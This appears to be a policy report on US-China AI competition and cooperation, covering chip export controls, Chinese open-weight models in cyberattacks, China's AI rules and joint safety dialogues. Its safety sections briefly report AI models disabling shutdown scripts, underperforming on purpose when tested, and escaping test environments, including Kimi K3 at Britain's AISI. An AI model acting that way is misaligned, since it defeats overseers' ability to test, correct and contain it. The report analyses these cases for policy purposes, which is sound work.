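The first controls, of October 7, 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security removed connection speed from the criteria, which stopped those sales. The bureau said the new rules were meant to reinforce the old ones and limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

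In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. It wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. At the same time, it warned that anyone using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking American law, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

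The Trump administration stopped H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 if the American government received 25% of the sales revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The bureau requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and it requires applicants to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

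After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, he also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

### The rule of November 16

Under the new rule on renting computing power, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, roughly equal to 760 H200s, which is far fewer than a company would need to train a frontier model. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster,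 the bureau counts linked sites together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work across them.

The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems for recommending products or social media posts are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

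Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil belong to WAICO, but the bureau did not give membership as a reason for the licence requirement.

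The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that Commerce issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). So Bessent's department drafted a major new restriction on Chinese AI while he was leading the American side of the AI talks. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

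China protested the rule on November 17. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

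### China's controls on rare earths and AI technology

China's strongest leverage against chip controls is its dominance in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, missiles and machinery. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in the United States and Europe soon ran short of them. When Trump allowed H20 sales again that July, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision was part of the deal on magnets.

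On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its Entity List to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. On October 9, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review requests case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with military uses. Trump threatened to cancel a planned meeting with Xi, but they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. Ng reported that their wider trade truce now runs until January 10, 2027.

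China has since begun to control AI technology itself. On October 16, 2026, it proposed restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the 23 technologies in advance, ChinaTalk noted in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

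The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. If China used the list to keep a model with strong hacking skills in the country, it would give up some foreign influence for the sake of safety. It could equally use the list to cut off a country during a dispute. The draft also makes China's complaints about American controls harder to accept as a matter of principle, because China now claims a similar right to decide which foreigners may have its technology.

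### Dependence on Chinese open-weight models

American officials worry about China's open-weight AI models as well as its chip purchases. On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint seven-month investigation into the models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compared them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

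IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives examples from the investigation. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops supporting it. But companies can rename a model and build it into other products, so it may be harder to find than a radio on a phone mast. The chairmen also fear that Chinese developers will start charging, and report that some new licences already require large commercial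 users to negotiate separate terms.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Trump administration had already ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI in October. China's commerce ministry replied that the order was discriminatory and that Chinese AI companies obeyed the laws of the countries where they worked. In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the United States would "make good use" of the two governments' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

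### Chinese models in cyberattacks

The charge that attackers use Chinese models is well supported. In Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), researchers said that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The House chairmen were most concerned about Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They cited an American developer's finding that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

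The chairmen's main foreign example is South Korea, where hackers broke into at least five lenders in late September and early October. The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches for weaknesses by itself. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, in southern China. CrowdStrike thought the motive was money and did not link the attacks to the Chinese government.

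The attacker also used American AI. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the American model Grok 4.6 alongside models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, all run through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Banning Chinese models would therefore have removed only some of the attacker's tools. The case is a better argument for the kind of incident channel the two governments had just agreed to create, since the victims, the suspect and the makers of the software were in three different countries.

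After a Korean bank was hacked, the Chinese developer of the AI agent ARTEX stopped updating it and closed its code, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). This was a private decision, and it did not affect copies that people already had. When the Chinese foreign ministry rejected Britain's hacking warnings in November, it did not discuss how to make open-weight models harder to misuse.

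### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In early September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The House chairmen later wrote that Chinese developers had used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers.

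On September 9, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the accusations in detail, but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The same day, the commerce ministry called distillation a normal technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

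The ministry is right that distillation is common, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. That does not answer the complaint about false accounts. But distilling American models does not fully explain China's success, because a developer still needs engineers and computing power to train a competitive model of its own.

### Whether controls destroy trust or give leverage

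Critics of the controls argue that the United States cannot keep restricting China's AI industry and expect the Chinese government to believe American warnings about AI. A Chinese official who wanted to tell Washington about a dangerous failure would have to persuade colleagues that the Americans would not use the information to justify the next restriction. The official would also know that the department running the talks had written the November rule. The best evidence for this argument is the Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegates turned to export controls.

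Controls may also weaken American influence in the long run. As China relies more on its own chips, it has less to lose from American restrictions, and the United States can learn less about Chinese computing power from American companies' sales.

Supporters answer that controls give the United States more time. If American developers are well ahead, they can pause to test a model without losing their lead. Amodei called for both a slowdown and continued limits on China for roughly this reason. With fewer chips, Chinese state hackers can also run fewer AI agents at once. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are still only months behind, though the gap might be smaller or gone without the controls. But the extra time makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety, and Trump has so far preferred to go faster.

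The argument about leverage, that the United States could offer chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety, is weaker. The Biden administration refused to bargain over its controls in Geneva, and the Trump administration has traded access to chips for rare earths and money. Bessent says Chinese companies are not buying many of the H200s they are allowed to buy. They still want computing power, or the United States would have had little reason to restrict renting it, but no American official has publicly offered to relax that rule in return for a promise about AI risk.

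### What happened to talks after each measure

If export controls had destroyed the basis for talks, China would likely have cancelled or delayed meetings after the main American measures. The table lists each measure with the next important contact that followed it.

| American measure | What happened next |
|---|---|
| First chip controls, October 7, 2022 | Xi met Biden in Bali on November 14 |
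| Tighter chip rules, October 17, 2023 | China attended the Bletchley summit on November 1, and Xi agreed to AI talks on November 15 |
| End of some licences to sell chips to Huawei, May 7, 2024 | The Geneva AI talks took place on May 14 |
| Controls on AI memory, December 2, 2024 | China banned sales of three minerals to the United States the next day, and the second round of AI talks never took place |
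| Warning about Huawei's chips, May 13, 2025 | Trade officials met in London on June 9 |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | China announced its rare-earth controls on October 9, and Xi met Trump on October 30 |
| Accusation of copying, early September 2026 | The governments held AI talks in New York on September 20 |
| Ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, October 2026 | Defence officials discussed crisis communication on November 2 and 3 |
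| Remote-access rule, November 16, 2026 | Xi met Trump on November 19 |

Only the December 2024 export controls were followed by the loss of planned AI talks. Biden had just seven weeks left in office, so the change of president explains that loss better than the controls do. China's public retaliation targeted trade.

China has cut off other talks, usually over Taiwan. It suspended several channels after Nancy Pelosi visited the island in 2022, and in July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. So China has been willing to suspend talks on serious shared risks, but over a dispute it considers more important than chips.

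Relaxing the controls did not quickly bring cooperation either. After Trump allowed H20 chip sales to China again in July 2025, more than a year passed before the governments held AI talks. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos contributed more to those talks than access to chips did.

The dates show only that contact continued, not whether Chinese officials said less than they would have without the controls. China also had good reasons to keep meeting Trump in 2026, including lower tariffs, so its willingness to attend does not reflect only its interest in AI safety. The latest case is unresolved. If the specialists' exchange due in November did not take place, the chip rule may have been one reason, although neither government has said so.

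### Whether China has set a condition

No known public statement by the Chinese government makes relief from export controls a condition of cooperating on AI risk. In July 2026 it told the United States to stop threatening sanctions on AI companies (China Daily, *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms*, 2026). In September the commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against distillation, but said in the same statement that China was willing to hold constructive and professional AI talks. The day after China condemned the remote-access rule, Xi called for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

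China has not openly made talks conditional on relief from chip controls, as it did with sanctions in 2023. That year it refused a meeting between the Chinese and American defence ministers while its own minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, and made clear that the sanctions were the obstacle.

Chinese officials ask for relief from the export controls, and they may have privately linked this request to cooperation on safety. The commerce ministry also says that AI talks must rest on "equality" and "mutual benefit", which would let China argue later that the controls make equal cooperation impossible. China has not yet had to choose whether to demand relief in return for cooperation, because the United States has asked it only to talk and to exchange warnings. If American officials asked Chinese companies to hold back their most capable open-weight models, which are one of China's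 main advantages in the competition, China would have a much stronger reason to demand chips in return.

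## What China does about AI risk at home

Since 2023, Chinese officials have told foreign audiences that AI must stay under human control. At home, China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly concern what those services show the public. It addresses dangerous capabilities and loss of control mainly through nonbinding guidance.

### What the law requires

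China has no single AI law and has built up its rules piece by piece. In March 2022 it began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies extended the system to generative AI.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it. The company sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there test the model themselves before passing the application to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

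The tests are mostly about content. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, listed 31 risks that companies should check for, beginning with breaches of "core socialist values" such as inciting subversion. Others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and invasions of privacy. A company's model has to refuse 95% of a set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To stop companies from passing by refusing everything, the model must also answer at least 95% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system. The list does not include the risk that a model might help someone make a pathogen or escape its operators' control.

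The registration rules also cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. An unreleased model can still do damage. OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

Some newer rules do more to protect consumers than to protect the Party. Labels on AI-generated content help people recognise fraud. In 2026 the government also finished binding rules on AI companions, which ban AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy. Providers must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. They also need a security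 assessment once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*.

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and it took effect in January 2026. It provides for state support for research and computing power and for better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents may matter more for the incident channel. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour. A Chinese power company would have to tell officials about a serious break-in by an AI agent, but a developer would not have to report that its model had deceived its testers.

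| Text | Binding | Main concern | Covers loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules, 2022 | Yes | Public opinion, treatment of users | No |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes | Content, training data, privacy | No |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Yes | Deception, tracing content | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes | Support for AI, general risk monitoring | Not specifically |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Yes | Addiction, protection of minors | No |
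| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Agents that exceed their authority | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | AI risks of all kinds | Yes, in detail |

This may be partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", including the security of the political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state considers safe AI are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even so, the registration system could help against other dangers, since officials who can keep a chatbot off the market for its answers about politics could also test whether it helps people make weapons.

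### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260 has published the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In the first edition, its experts wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and competes with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also listed more than 30 measures for developers and users, such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reported.

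The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14, ten days before Xi visited the White House. It describes some of these dangers as having already happened, citing reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also points to signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and calls for people to monitor whether AI development outruns human control.

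The committee acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly check them. It counts "export controls" among the safety risks, since they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The 2023 Initiative also combined safety concerns with complaints about American policy.

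The framework is voluntary. In *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a television discussion, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies. So companies that want to stay on good terms with the Cyberspace Administration have a reason to follow it. But they can't easily know which parts officials will insist on, and the committee names innovation as the first priority.

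China has begun turning some of these ideas into more practical instructions. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper actions, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI thought the committee was mostly concerned with immediate problems such as data leaks, though the committee also proposed limits on how independently agents can act.

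Not everyone in the Chinese system considers loss of control over AI urgent. In late 2025 a large state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

At the Paris summit in February 2025, research bodies launched China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a new government agency, and includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

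The association has given Chinese specialists a place to discuss extreme risks in public. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety at the 2025 World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The association's influence at home is less clear. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence. It has no known power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Britain's AISI has published tests of Chinese models' hacking skills, but the association is not known to have published anything similar in its own name. Its members do test models, but foreign governments looking for a Chinese partner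 must still work out whether to approach the association, one of its members or the regulator.

### The promise of faster legislation

On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The agency also plans safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Officials gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

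The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. Chinese scholars have written several drafts of their own. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, one draft added protection for whistleblowers. This would help officials learn about dangers that a company preferred to hide.

The planning agency's main job in AI is to promote it, so its version of a comprehensive law may deal more with data and computing power than with limits on developers. China's work on international standards has also focused mostly on applications. Officials said in November that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The other 29 cover more general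 subjects, including security and trustworthiness.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. The author, who signed as Qing Yuan and listed no official position, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The author also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, it could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

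The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations and American policy. Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls and exclusive "small circles" for making it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That would build trust slowly but delay work on the danger the essay describes as most alarming.

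The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, which often carries Xi's speeches. Its editors probably wouldn't print a warning about human survival if they thought the leadership would object. They reran the passage on their website on November 27, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

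But ministries do not have to act on an essay in *Qiushi*, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down. Xi's statement in July that AI should always remain under human control carries much more weight, though it is less specific. The journal also publishes arguments for faster AI development, including a May essay in which Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of CAICT, described it as a strategic question for China.

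Chinese companies are not behaving as if the Party had told them to avoid an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The essay makes it easier for officials and scientists to talk about extreme risks in China, but only a rule or a delayed model would show that the government had acted on them.

### What Chinese companies have promised

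In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to have safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered the commitments. According to China Media Project, Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States.

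The consensus was weaker on what to do about a dangerous model. Several Western companies have published frontier safety frameworks that set out which abilities would worry them, how they will test for these and what they will do if they find them. Some frameworks include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. None of the 12 companies METR listed at the time was Chinese, although Z.ai had promised a framework in Seoul. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had made the same promise and was also missing from the list.

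The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has gone further than the companies. In 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", at which a developer should stop work on a model or withdraw it. The framework, which does not bind Chinese companies, covers seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line in tests that year.

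Chinese AI companies seem to be improving their own safety practices. Concordia AI's 2026 newsletters, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot AI limited its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance set up a safety department. A staged release gives defenders some time to prepare, but only until the weights are public. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that at least seven Chinese developers release highly capable open-weight models.

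### How outsiders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade companies on their public record and their answers to a survey. For the December 2025 grades, the experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Published frontier safety framework |
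|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | Yes |
| xAI | US | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | No |
| Meta | US | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | No |

The three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) did badly, but so did two of the five American ones. Z.ai and xAI both disclosed more than before about how they assess risks. The reviewers also criticised the American frameworks, because they thought Meta would act too late and xAI had not explained what would happen if a model crossed its thresholds. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that its method may be unfair to Chinese companies, because it rewards voluntary self-regulation, which matters less in a country that already regulates AI.

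Concordia AI tests the models themselves. Its risk index combines how well a model performs dangerous tasks with how well its safeguards work, so a capable model can still score low if it refuses to help. In late 2025, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that the highest scores had risen over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, peaked early and then improved in some areas.

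More recent results are worse. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, using a second version of its tests, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from the new tests. The same month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AISI, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials have criticised similar behaviour in American models.

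CAICT also tests Chinese models. It found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. But when it tested 15 models from three companies, it left most of the names out of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported. Leaving names out may encourage companies to take part, but it keeps customers and foreign governments from knowing which models to avoid.

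### How officials enforce the rules

Sceptics doubt that published rules restrain Chinese companies when the government wants them to win. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum essay about possible AI treaties, points out that China's political system is not meant to have independent regulators. The Party could therefore overrule an official who wanted to stop a leading company's model, and the public might never hear of it.

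China enforces its rules on content. During a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration said it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Its targets included face-swapping tools and services that had not registered. Chinese officials are not known to have punished a developer or delayed a model because the model was too good at hacking or could escape control. They may have done so privately, since Chinese regulators often call in companies without announcing it.

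Chinese regulators can act forcefully even though they are not independent. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data, after removing its apps from Chinese app stores. If the Party's leaders decided that a model was dangerous, the agency could probably stop its release faster than any American regulator could. It is less clear whether the leaders would do so for the sake of safety if it weakened China's position in the competition.

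American and European rules on extreme risks are also new. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Congress has passed no national equivalent. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and the European Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026.

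*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, another forum essay, argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53 would make China's appeals for cooperation more credible. It claims that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. The December 2025 grades only partly support this, since Z.ai and DeepSeek received the same D as xAI. But the proposal has a practical advantage over most diplomatic promises, because China could adopt such rules without anyone else's agreement, and if they required developers to publish their safety frameworks, foreigners could easily check whether they had.

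## Shared safety research and ways to check promises

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on stricter limits for AI than their governments have accepted. They did this mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five unofficial meetings since 2023. Researchers have also listed shared priorities in Singapore and studied how one country could check another's promises, but most of the technical methods for this are not ready.

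### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have all worked on the International AI Safety Report, started the dialogues in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The participants warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI.

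At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five "red lines". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for a world in which no AI system:

- can copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help;
- acts to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- can carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
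- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits, and they wanted governments to register the largest training runs. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Bletchley declaration, issued four months earlier, had nothing comparable.

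Several of the red lines concern what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A company could therefore cross the line on cyberattacks by building a model skilled enough to carry them out. Developers had probably approached or crossed that line by April 2026, when the same group wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.

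The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now campaigns on its dangers, took part. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked governments to keep safety research separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. They also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund verification research.

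In Shanghai in July 2025, the group said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' safety efforts. The signatories included Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed. Around the same time, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. The official summary of the meeting mentions AI safety but not which risks they discussed.

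The London meeting of April 2026 was more urgent and more practical. Its statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that groups with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking skill at which a model would be tested and its release delayed. They wanted this agreement to be a "legal compact" and not just a voluntary promise, particularly for open-weight models. They said the United States and China had a special responsibility for coordination.

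Five months later, the two governments agreed to create their incident channel, which resembles the cross-border sharing of threat information that the London group called for. Alarm about Mythos explains that agreement better than the scientists' statement does. Neither government has accepted the proposal for delayed releases. The dialogues may have had more influence on Chinese researchers than on the two governments. Scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the 2025 statement, and the laboratory published its own red lines that month.

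The agreements reached at these meetings show that Chinese and Western experts can settle on precise wording. They are weak evidence of what most Chinese or American engineers think, because the people who attend already worry about extreme risks. Official diplomacy has moved more slowly. In October 2026, two years after the Venice proposal, about 400 researchers were still calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

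Other unofficial talks have aimed to prepare for official ones. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discussed loss of control over AI with people in Shanghai and Beijing before Trump's visit in May 2026. Kelly argued that if Americans stayed away, others would write the rules.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has brought together a wider group to decide what safety researchers should work on. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the first meeting, on April 26, 2025, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They sorted research problems into three areas: measuring risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use. They proposed no limits on AI, which made it easier for companies to take part.

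The second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area: preparing society for attacks and failures that developers do not prevent. It did so because misuse had grown despite the existing safeguards.

The contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. China's CAICT took part alongside the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. Singapore thus gave Chinese testers some of the contact they lack through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Nobody from CAISI, the American testing body, is listed as a contributor.

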